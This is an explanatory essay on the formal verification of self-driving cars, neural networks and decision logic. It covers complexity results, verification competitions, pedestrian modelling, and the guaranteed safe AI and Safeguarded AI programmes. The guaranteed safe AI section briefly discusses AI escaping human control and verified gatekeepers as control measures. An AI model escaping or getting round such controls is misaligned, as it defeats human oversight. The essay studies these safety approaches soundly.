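The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some values make every clause true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and computes "not c" as 1 − c. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

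y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal the number of clauses, so any input that meets the constraint satisfies the formula.

The inputs of a real network can also lie between 0 and 1, so the proof has to exclude values such as ½. Katz and colleagues try to do this by requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, to lie between 0 and ε. This fails because the expression is 0 at x = ½, which satisfies the constraint. The theorem still holds, because the proof can instead require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0, which for inputs from 0 to 1 is true only at x = 0 and x = 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that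 the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Planning with imperfect information

A planner that receives only noisy reports has to choose actions that work well on average over everything the reports might mean. The usual model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which actions have random outcomes and the planner never sees the true state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether any plan for such a process keeps the expected cost within a given limit is PSPACE-complete, even if the input lists every state explicitly and the plan has no more steps than there are states. If the planner can see the true state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

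The extra difficulty comes from the number of histories a plan has to cover. If the detector can give three different reports, a ten-step plan has to fix an action for 29,524 possible histories, including the empty one at the start. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with computation done in advance, a planner probably cannot choose the best action quickly on the road.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, which means no algorithm can always determine whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability, even if the planner receives no reports. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*.

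Both results are about finding a plan, and checking a finished planner is easier. Once engineers have fixed the planner's rules and given it a finite memory, the planner, detector and pedestrian form an ordinary product with known probabilities. A tool can then compute the probability of a collision in time polynomial in the number of combined states. That number may still be enormous, but the planner's uncertainty adds no further difficulty. A car also needs only a plan that is safe enough, not the best possible one.

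### Continuous motion

A *hybrid automaton* models a machine that switches between modes, such as cruising and braking, while quantities such as distance change continuously. *What's Decidable About Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) covers models in which each quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range in each mode, for example a distance that shrinks by 10 to 11 metres per second. Reachability, the problem of determining whether the model can ever enter a given state, is decidable and PSPACE-complete if every quantity restarts from a fixed range of values whenever its range of rates changes. Without that condition it is undecidable, even if only one quantity has two possible rates and all the others are simple clocks.

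A braking car does not meet the condition, because its distance from the crossing does not restart when it changes mode. But the undecidability proof depends on unlimited precision. It stores a counter that can grow without limit as an exact real number, for instance storing the count n as 2⁻ⁿ. If the unit is a metre, then after 50 increments the model has to distinguish lengths smaller than a proton, and no sensor, brake or tyre is that precise.

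Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) show in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* that an algorithm can always finish if all quantities and times are bounded and it may ignore differences smaller than a chosen δ. It answers either that the model is safe or that a change of size δ could make it unsafe. The second answer may be a false alarm for the exact model, but few engineers would want to release a car that a millimetre's difference could make unsafe. Allowing this tolerance makes the problem decidable, but the algorithm may still take exponential time.

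### Generating a planner from its requirements

In *synthesis*, a tool tries to generate a planner from its requirements instead of checking one that people have written. It returns either a strategy that meets the requirements whatever the environment does, or evidence that no such strategy exists. Such evidence can reveal conflicting requirements. For example, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point to two official driving handbooks in Singapore. One suggests leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked car, and the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked beside such a line in a narrow lane, no strategy lets another car pass it while obeying both rules.

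*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) gives an algorithm for building a reactive system from requirements written in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually". The algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the length of the requirements, and Rosner later proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Translating the requirements into a machine that monitors them can account for one exponential. The other arises because the planner has to act at every step without knowing what the environment will do later.

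Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar (2006) described a much cheaper class of requirements, *GR(1)*, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*. Besides rules about the start and about single steps, a GR(1) requirement has the form

(□◇a₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇aₘ) → (□◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇gₙ),

where □◇ means "again and again". If the environment keeps fulfilling each assumption a, the system has to keep reaching each goal g. For the crossing, the assumption could be that the crossing is empty again and again, and the goal that the car drives on again and again. A step rule would forbid the car to enter while a pedestrian is on the crossing.

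Synthesis then takes time at most proportional to N³, where N is the number of states. For one pedestrian, N is 1.44 million and N³ is about 3 × 10¹⁸. Tools that handle whole sets of states at once usually need far fewer steps than this limit, but N still grows exponentially with the number of pedestrians. The form also lets a car avoid having to reach its goal by making the assumption false. The car can do this by stopping so close to a pedestrian that she never dares to finish crossing.

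GR(1) synthesis normally assumes that the planner sees the true state. If the planner sees only the detector's reports, the tool may have to consider every set of states that the reports could leave possible, and N states have 2ᴺ sets. With several planners, there may be no algorithm that solves every case. In *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (1990), Pnueli and Rosner proved that synthesis is undecidable for two components that each receive inputs the other cannot see. Two cars that rely on their own sensors and do not communicate are such components.

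### What the tools solve now

Competitions show how far real problems are from the worst case, at least for neural networks. In the annual VNN-COMP, verification tools are given a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

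| Problems | Network | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Changes to one or more pixels of a photograph | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| Safety conditions for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
| Simplified object detector | pictures of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 of 72 |
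| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | six image networks | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |

Katz and colleagues tested their method on the aircraft problems in 2017, when solving one could take from seconds to days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The networks had not changed, so all of this progress came from better methods and faster hardware.

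One set of problems even uses the construction from the hardness proof. Its organiser turned 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, and four tools solved every one. NP-completeness means that difficulty must eventually grow quickly for some formulas, but the proof does not establish at what size this happens.

The number of parameters, the values a network learns in training, is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but left 77 of 200 unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers multiply changing quantities by one another, which is harder to approximate than ReLU. The organisers of the transformer set also removed problems that a simple method could solve and those with easily found counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems,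 but it gave ten wrong answers in other sets, and false proofs are hard to detect in a set with almost no counterexamples.

An experiment with unselected pictures gives a fairer estimate of how often tools fail. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of the six robustly trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. About 5% of the runs timed out. Widening one of the networks raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but also raised its share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. Designers who want a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

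The solved problems are also much narrower than "the detector never misses a pedestrian". Fewer than half of them involve pictures, and those mostly concern small changes to a single picture. In a set about camera movement, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems, but the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 42 km/h covers in less than a microsecond. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any sign safe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that tools can express as current challenges. The NP-complete question cannot be posed for the requirement that matters most, because nobody has linear constraints that describe every possible picture of a pedestrian.

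Most problems in VNN-COMP concern a single pass through a network. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for physical systems that contain neural networks. There the requirement concerns the states of the controlled machine over time. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues describe one benchmark in the category's 2019 report. The car in front brakes suddenly, and the tool has to determine whether the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controller receives speeds and distances as numbers, not as pictures. Each of its outputs affects the next input, so any imprecision in the tool's approximation of one step carries over into the next. A tool can therefore handle each pass well and still be unable to prove that the car stays safe beyond the first few seconds.

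*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) argues for testing cars in simulation instead of verifying them, partly because verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The competition results weaken that argument, since tools now routinely solve many NP-hard problems. Two of the paper's other arguments do not depend on computing power. The first is that other drivers can cause a crash whatever the car does, so no car is safe in every scenario. The second is that proofs about separate subsystems do not guarantee that the subsystems are safe together.

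### Proofs written by AI

AI systems became much better at formal mathematics in 2026, including proofs that a computer can check line by line. This could make theorem proving take far less work. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues report that proving an 8,700-line operating-system kernel correct took about 20 person-years.

Much of that kind of work is finding conditions that every step preserves, and a wrong guess does little harm because the proof checker rejects it. For the car at the crossing, the natural guess is the stopping condition v² ≤ 2bd. If the brakes respond only after a delay τ, the check fails because the car travels a further distance vτ before it starts to slow. The correct condition is vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ d. At 11.7 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of one second, the car needs 23.1 metres to stop instead of 11.4. An AI system could propose thousands of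 such corrections and learn from each failed check.

Some safety proofs may be too long for anyone to write down. A counterexample for a ReLU network is short, since it is a single input. If every safe network also had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has short evidence. For products of components, the same assumption would make NP equal to PSPACE. Theorists consider both equalities very unlikely. If they are right, some true safety claims have no short, quickly checkable proof in any system of logic, so a better prover would not find one. An AI system might still suggest a different planner or network that does have a short proof, which would often be good enough.

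VNN-COMP 2026 offers some early evidence of how AI changes the work of building verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers and solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, whose methods researchers had developed over many years. An older tool from the same group, nnenum, came eleventh. Bak is an expert who helps to organise the competition, so a beginner might not have got as far. Vibecheck also had difficulty with the same kinds of problem as α,β-CROWN, leaving unsolved 89 of the 200 transformer problems and 27 of the 60 problems with robustly trained networks.

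AI helped to write Vibecheck, which is a program rather than a proof, so its users have to trust the code. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require tools to produce a checkable proof whenever they declare a network safe. It would then matter much less whether a person or an AI had written the tool.

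A proof checker cannot determine whether a proof's assumptions about the environment are true. An AI system could correctly prove that Chen and Jiang's faulty car is safe among quick, law-abiding pedestrians, but the car would still hit someone who walks slowly.

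## Can the environment be modelled well enough for a proof to mean anything?

Some systems have environments that can be modelled well enough. Seshia and colleagues name two successes of formal verification: device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware, and cache coherence protocols, which keep a chip's copies of the same data consistent. Both have a well-defined boundary with their environment. The rest of the computer can affect a driver only through certain signals and function calls, so engineers can build a model in which any of these may arrive at any time. This over-approximates the real environment, but a well-written driver can usually cope with the extra behaviour.

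A car in rush-hour traffic has no such boundary. Seshia and colleagues argue that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. At the crossing, the pedestrian's position and speed matter, but so might the direction she is looking in, the bus she wants to catch, the dog she is holding, or a friend calling her from across the road. An engineer can keep adding to this list but cannot establish that it is complete.

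Even a complete list of the environment's variables would not specify what each one may do. Seshia and colleagues expect a permissive model to produce so many false bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. A restrictive model produces fewer false reports, but it may leave out real dangers.

A calculation shows how sharp this dilemma can be. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian who stands 2 metres from its path. The car takes τ = 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at b = 6 m/s², and the pedestrian needs t seconds to reach its path. If she sets off while the car is far away, it can stop. If she sets off when it is very close, its front has passed before she gets there. The car is safe from hitting her with its front if these two cases cover every distance, which requires

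vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ vt, or v ≤ 2b(t − τ).

If the pedestrian walks at no more than 1.5 m/s, the car can safely pass at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h). If she might run at 3 m/s, the limit drops to 2 m/s (about 7 km/h). At 4 m/s she reaches the car's path in half a second, and no speed is safe. A proof that the car is safe at 36 km/h therefore has to assume that nobody runs, which is false because children run.

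Most of the counterexamples in the permissive model show people doing things that are possible but rare. A model that only separates the possible from the impossible cannot distinguish rare behaviour from common behaviour.

### Four ways to model a pedestrian

| Model of the pedestrian | What the state has to include | What a proof means |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic: she may take any action on a list at any time | Her position and speed | The car never hits her, whatever she does, as long as it is on the list. |
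| Probabilistic: every action has a probability | Also anything that changes the probabilities, such as hurry or fog | The risk of a collision is below a limit, if the probabilities are right. |
| Learned: a program predicts her actions from recordings of other people | Also the program's inputs and memory | The result holds for people who behave as the program predicts. |
| Game-theoretic: she chooses the action that serves her goals best | Also her goals and what she expects the car to do | The result holds for people who have those goals and choose well. |

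The nondeterministic model needs the fewest states because it can omit pedestrians' intentions. In the earlier count, this reduces the number of states per pedestrian from 180 to 60, and the total for five pedestrians by a factor of 243. The model's drawback is the dilemma about running.

A probabilistic model can include pedestrians who run into the road and still treat them as rare. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, a pedestrian runs out when the car can no longer stop. A car that passes 50 pedestrians a day would hit about two people a year. If the true figure is one in a million, it would hit about one person every 55 years. Engineers who do not know the figure can give the verification tool a range. Convex Markov decision processes, which Seshia and colleagues mention, represent uncertainty about learned probabilities in this way. The tool then computes the worst case within the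 range. For a range from one in a million to one in 10,000, it could guarantee only that the car hits no more than about two people a year.

Recordings of real pedestrians could narrow the range, but they contain few examples of rare behaviour. Even if three people in 10,000 run out, there is a 5% chance that 10,000 recorded encounters include nobody who does. Seshia and colleagues also discuss *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve. Its accuracy depends on the amount and quality of the data and on which quantities the designer chose to record. If the designer recorded only distances and speeds, the program cannot learn that people who are reading their phones look up late.

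A learned model can also need many more states. Suppose the program predicts a pedestrian's next move from her last ten positions. If she can stay put or move one cell in either direction at each step, the 20 possible positions give up to 394,000 possible sequences.

High average accuracy is weak evidence of safety. A program that correctly predicts what 9,999 pedestrians in 10,000 will do, but misses the one who runs, would look excellent in most tests. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that such a model is safe. Errors in the model's observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when it is updated.

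Game-theoretic models describe why people act as they do. Schwarting and colleagues report that researchers commonly model other road users as maximising some expected reward. Suppose the pedestrian wants to cross soon but cares far more about not being hit. If the car visibly keeps its speed, her best choice is to wait. In this model, a car that never slows down is provably safe, but on a real road it could hit someone who had not noticed it. If the model instead makes a collision her goal, she will take any allowed action that leads to one, so the proof has to cover every action the nondeterministic model allows.

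### People react to the car

Recordings of pedestrians show how they reacted to the cars of the time. Suppose a company collects data with a planner that slows down early, then replaces it with one that brakes later and harder. Pedestrians who took the early slowing as a signal to cross may now wait, or start to cross and turn back. The old recordings contain no examples of either reaction, however many hours they cover.

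*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) applies this argument to simulators. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts the accident probability of one driving policy to within 10⁻⁹. They then switch to a new policy that, with probability 10⁻⁸, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not include that reaction, because the old policy never provoked it. Its prediction for the new policy can then be wrong by ten times the permitted error.

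Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that validating a realistic simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. In a footnote they go further and call it "even harder" than creating a safe automated driver. Their example supports the first claim. To check the simulator's accident rate for a new policy, engineers would have to drive that policy among real people for a very long time, which the simulator was meant to avoid. But the example does not show that building a safe car is any easier. It also concerns simulators that must predict tiny probabilities correctly. A proof over a nondeterministic model does not need these probabilities, although the model's list of actions must include those of the confused drivers.

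People may also change their behaviour even when the policy stays the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles in the first year would then be weak evidence of safety in the third. Pedestrians could likewise learn that automated cars always stop, and step out with less care.

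### The freezing-robot problem

Leaving people's reactions to the robot out of the model is one cause of the freezing-robot problem. If a planner predicts each person separately, uncertainty about where everyone will be grows quickly, until no action looks safe and the robot stops. Schwarting and colleagues add that the robot may instead take evasive or arbitrary paths through the crowd, which can be dangerous.

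Better prediction does not always help. A car that is 4.5 metres long and accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² needs about 2.9 seconds to clear a crossing 4 metres wide. If somebody steps onto the crossing every two seconds, a planner that predicts all their paths perfectly but treats those paths as fixed will wait as long as people keep coming, although somebody would probably pause if the car edged forward.

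Besides better prediction, Schwarting and colleagues describe two remedies. The first is to model how people respond to each action the car might take. This indirectly assumes that the car can control everyone else, so it may drive aggressively if the model is wrong. The second is to predict the movements of the car and the people around it jointly, assuming that they make room for each other.

Both remedies make the proof harder. The frozen car is safe but violates the liveness property. To prove both properties for a busy crossing, engineers have to assume that people sometimes give way. If a pedestrian does not give way, the car may hit them.

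### Unknown unknowns

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by choosing a narrow scene, where they can decide in advance what the environment contains. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists case studies of this kind, including robot football, a domestic assistant in a test house, and two automated cars that meet a wrong-way driver on a three-lane road.

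Leahy and colleagues are more concerned with "unknown unknowns". They write that real environments contain many of these, especially when a system works somewhere its designers did not plan for, when the surroundings change over time, or when the system itself changes them. Engineers cannot model what they do not know about, so they have to rely on expectations of what could happen.

The system usually also has its own model of the world, which it uses to make decisions. Leahy and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify that this internal model matches the environment, and that its effects on the system's behaviour are poorly understood. Suppose pedestrians enter the road only from the pavement in both the planner's internal model and the environment model the engineers use for the proof. The planner passes the check, but neither model includes a passenger stepping out of a parked van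 on the traffic side.

Leahy and colleagues want methods that detect when a model no longer reflects the world. A run-time monitor can detect that a car has broken a requirement, and other software can flag a camera image unlike the training data, but neither was designed to recognise that the model is wrong. They also want to distinguish a system that has left its intended operating conditions from one whose model describes those conditions incorrectly. A car designed for dry roads that meets snow has left its conditions and should probably stop driving. If roadworks have moved a crossing by 20 metres, the car may be well within its conditions, but its map is wrong.

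### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless want to base the safety of advanced AI on explicit models of the world. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. This extends the standard question of S, E and P to any AI system, including ones far more capable than a self-driving car. Seshia and Wing, who had both written about that question earlier, are among the 17 authors.

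"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. At Level 0 there is no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a machine-learned model of cause and effect that people test against models from science. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited such a model. A Level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, so it allows everything those laws allow. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. "The software never presses the brake and the accelerator together" could be a Level 5 property if it refers only to the software's commands. The crossing property fails at Level 5 because some possible worlds contain pedestrians whom no car can avoid.

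A single proof can combine a strict model of the car with a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, which may include probabilities, and checking that the specification holds for all of them. This keeps the model understandable, but engineers must still decide how large the set should be. If it includes running at 3 m/s, the car in the earlier example is limited to 7 km/h.

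The paper gives three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the proof can account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, an ε of one in a million guarantees the property for one hour with a probability of only about 96.5%. Meeting Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' target of one fatality in 10⁹ hours would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

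Another answer is that an AI system could escape human control only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so if escape is possible, accurate world models must be too. This argument does not apply to cars, which become more dangerous when they predict people badly. Even for advanced AI, people might not be able to read the accurate model or prove anything about it. The last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least makes them visible. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

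### Critics and replies

In an essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objected that advocates promise failure rates of 0% for complex software in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper makes no such promise, because the specification may set a limit on the probability of harm.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answered a wider range of critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, a proof can rely on the claim that the temperature is below 50 degrees, if that is true, without knowing the exact temperature. But an accurate claim may be too weak to use. "No pedestrian moves faster than 13 m/s" is accurate, since no sprinter has run that fast. Under this assumption, though, the car in the earlier example could not, at any speed, safely pass anyone within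 6.5 metres of its path.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and turned down co-authorship, made a similar objection in the comments. He found it absurd to claim that anyone can build over-approximations that are both sound and informative enough for important safety properties. He also complained that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI to argue that it is necessary. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

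Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, replied that engineers can often design the problem so that they need no such model. His example is a DNA synthesis machine. Nobody has to model which sequences would harm people, because a safety board can list the permitted sequences and a *gatekeeper*, a verified checking program, can block all others. This replaces a complicated environment with a narrow interface like that of a device driver. The counterpart for a car would be a fenced lane that pedestrians cannot enter, which would make the proof much easier but would not help a car that has to drive through a city.

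The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the proposal. Its *Safeguarded AI* web page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he had cancelled a phase that would have developed specialised AI because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall that could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

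Ammann, who has since become director, reports in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that £18 million moved from the cancelled phase to general tools for modelling and proof. She also judges that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now starts with cybersecurity.

The stated reasons for this choice are urgency, faster feedback and earlier successes with verified software, not the difficulty of modelling people. But the choice also moves the programme towards systems with well-defined interfaces, where Seshia and colleagues would expect environment models to work. A firewall's environment is mainly the messages that can reach it. The programme's possible applications also include robots that operate among people, but a verified firewall would not answer the question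 about human psychology.

### Environment models written by AI

Writing a detailed environment model by hand takes a lot of work, and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) could do much of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write *probabilistic programs*, which describe part of the world in code that includes random choices. Such code is readable, but they expect that making it predict accurately will be one of the main difficulties.

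*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that already produce parts of environment models for testing. TARGET translates traffic regulations into a small formal language, checks the result against the rules of that language, and searches for suitable routes and values to create a runnable test. SAFE reconstructs the participants, conditions and causes of crashes from accident reports, including sketches of the road. These reports record some of the ways people actually behave on the road, rather than how they should behave.

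Zheng and colleagues treat everything a foundation model writes as a candidate that needs an independent check, because a plausible specification may still be wrong. They list checks for correct syntax, consistent types, freedom from contradiction, a traceable link to the original requirements, and agreement with observed behaviour. Suppose an AI model writes that pedestrians start crossing only on green and take no more than four seconds, as in Chen and Jiang's first model. These assumptions have correct syntax and types, and they do not contradict each other. If they did, they would rule out all behaviour and make every safety claim true. A reviewer who traced them to their sources would find the green light in the traffic rules but probably no source for the four seconds. A comparison with recordings would show that both assumptions are false, provided that the recordings include somebody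 who takes longer than four seconds and somebody who crosses on red.

A second AI model could review the first one's work, but models trained on similar text may well overlook the same things, much as fog can make a detector miss the same object several times in a row. In the worst case, the second review would add nothing.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn their world models as they operate and build a symbolic version that a verification tool can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error of the simplified model. Engineers could include this error in the proof. But an agent can measure the error only in situations it has experienced, and a new policy may lead it into unfamiliar ones.

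Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Her programme is funding tools to help them, for example by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. An auditor can easily see that a model limits crossings to four seconds, but without such tools may not notice that it contains no parked vans.

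## How are planners and decision logic checked, and how much of the environment do those checks include?

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty of modelling the environment by checking only the planning and decision software. How much of the environment the check still includes depends on whether it covers a single plan, the planner that produces plans, or the decision logic that chooses a mode or goal, such as stopping or driving on.

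### Plans, planners and modes

A single plan is the easiest to check. Suppose a planner has fixed the car's movements for the next five seconds, or 50 steps. The car's state at every step is then known, and the tool only has to compute where pedestrians could be. The detector's reports no longer matter, which leaves 60 states per pedestrian, or 3,000 combinations of state and step. Because a fixed plan does not respond to pedestrians, the tool can check five of them one at a time if the model also lets each act independently of the others. That makes 15,000 combinations, compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁵ states for the full product. The result covers only five seconds of one drive, and every new plan needs a new check.

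Decision logic responds to events, so a check has to cover many sequences of them. But the logic usually has a short list of inputs, such as "battery low", and a short list of outputs, such as "land".

A planner is the hardest of the three to check, because a proof has to cover every plan it might produce. Most planners are search programs that compare many possible trajectories and return the best one, so a model checker has to determine the result of that search for every state it visits. A tiny change in the input can switch the result from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, so the model checker cannot rely on neighbouring states leading to similar plans.

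The state also has to include whatever the planner stores between runs, such as the previous plan or the seed of a random-number generator. If a planner stores its last path as ten points, each in one of 20 positions, the path alone can take up to about 10¹³ values.

### Checking choices against beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, leave the real world out of the check. They argue that the crucial thing to verify is that the decision logic never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. A belief here is a statement in the program's memory, such as "thruster x is broken", and it may be false. They check □B¬bad, where B means "the program believes", instead of the usual safety property □¬bad.

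They give two main reasons. Decision logic often replaces a human pilot or operator, so people want to know whether it would make the same decisions as a human given the same information. Also, a detailed model of the world contains many assumptions that are hard to find, even for the people who wrote it.

In Dennis and colleagues' method, engineers examine the code that turns sensor readings into beliefs and list every belief the decision logic could receive from it. A program model checker then runs the actual decision program. Whenever the program takes an action, the checker tries every combination of the listed beliefs, returning to earlier points in the run to continue with a different combination. Any combination can follow any other, even a contradictory one in which a driver brakes and accelerates at once. The researchers point out that a broken sensor could report this.

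The number of combinations still limits the method. In the satellite example, the program receives beliefs about the satellite's position in a formation, the plans for reaching each position, which thrusters are broken and which fuel lines are in use. With eight positions, three thrusters and two fuel lines per thruster, there are 25 possible beliefs. If each can be present or absent, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million, after every action.

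Dennis and colleagues therefore restricted the inputs. With one target position and no thruster failures, the check covered 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of the three thrusters could fail, it covered 16,609 states in 79 minutes, or about 3.5 states per second. At that speed, checking the crossing with one pedestrian would take almost five days instead of 1.4 seconds. They could check another property, which involved repairs, with only one thruster because the model with three became too large to build in reasonable time.

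The check still found errors that simulation and physical tests had missed. For example, the program had no plan for a new thruster failure reported after it had aborted a manoeuvre.

### When the beliefs are false

Dennis and colleagues also verified a smaller example, in which a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. In the published program, the robot records that it is in the next square before it sends the command to its motors. A robot with jammed wheels would therefore come to believe that it had searched all nine squares and could leave. The property would still hold, because it covers only what the robot believes.

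The proof that the robot finds the person required three additional assumptions. The robot sees the person exactly when both are in the same square, its belief about its own position is always right, and the person does not move. Without the last assumption, the person could crawl into a square that the robot has already searched.

They also proved that an adaptive cruise control accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. A different program calculates whether the distance is safe. Suppose that program left out a one-second reaction time, during which the car might still be accelerating at 2 m/s². At 30 m/s, with braking of 6 m/s², the "safe" distance would be 41 metres too short, but the decision logic would still pass the check.

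The Uber car in Tempe may well have satisfied the property "the car never drives on when it believes there is a pedestrian in its path", because its software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. A proof about beliefs rules out one cause of accidents, a bad decision based on correct information. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not the effects of those decisions on the world.

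### One drone and five model checkers

In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet include more of the environment, as logical assumptions. They checked the decision logic of a real drone that inspects pylons. The logic reads 16 variables, such as the battery level, the state of the radio link and whether an obstacle blocks the path. These have 221,184 possible combinations, and for each one the logic specifies which of 17 actions to take. They wanted to prove that the drone lands only in landing zones, never flies without permission, notifies its operator of problems such as a low battery, and eventually completes the inspection under normal circumstances.

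Verification of the drone began without any assumptions, so every variable could take any value at every step. When a model checker found a counterexample, the researchers added an assumption that excluded it and ran the check again, until the property held. The final list includes the assumptions that the drone changes location only while flying, that it eventually takes off if it keeps trying, and that the radio link is never lost.

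This procedure produces assumptions sufficient for a proof, but it does not establish that they are true. One assumption concerns the radio link, which can fail, and the drone's own logic has a state for a lost link. Some assumption of this kind was unavoidable, because no decision logic could notify the operator without a working link. Another assumption is that only the actions "take off" and "land" change whether the drone is flying, which rules out a crash. The study also assumes that all 16 variables are always correct.

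Dinh and Holvoet tried five model checkers on the full logic and on a small version with 6 variables, 64 combinations and 6 actions. Each tool had 20 minutes per property. The times in the table are for proofs with all the necessary assumptions.

| Tool | Method | Small version (3 properties) | Full version (4 properties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProB | Visits states one by one | All, in 1.6 to 31 seconds | None |
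| SPIN | Visits states one by one | One, in 0.5 seconds | None |
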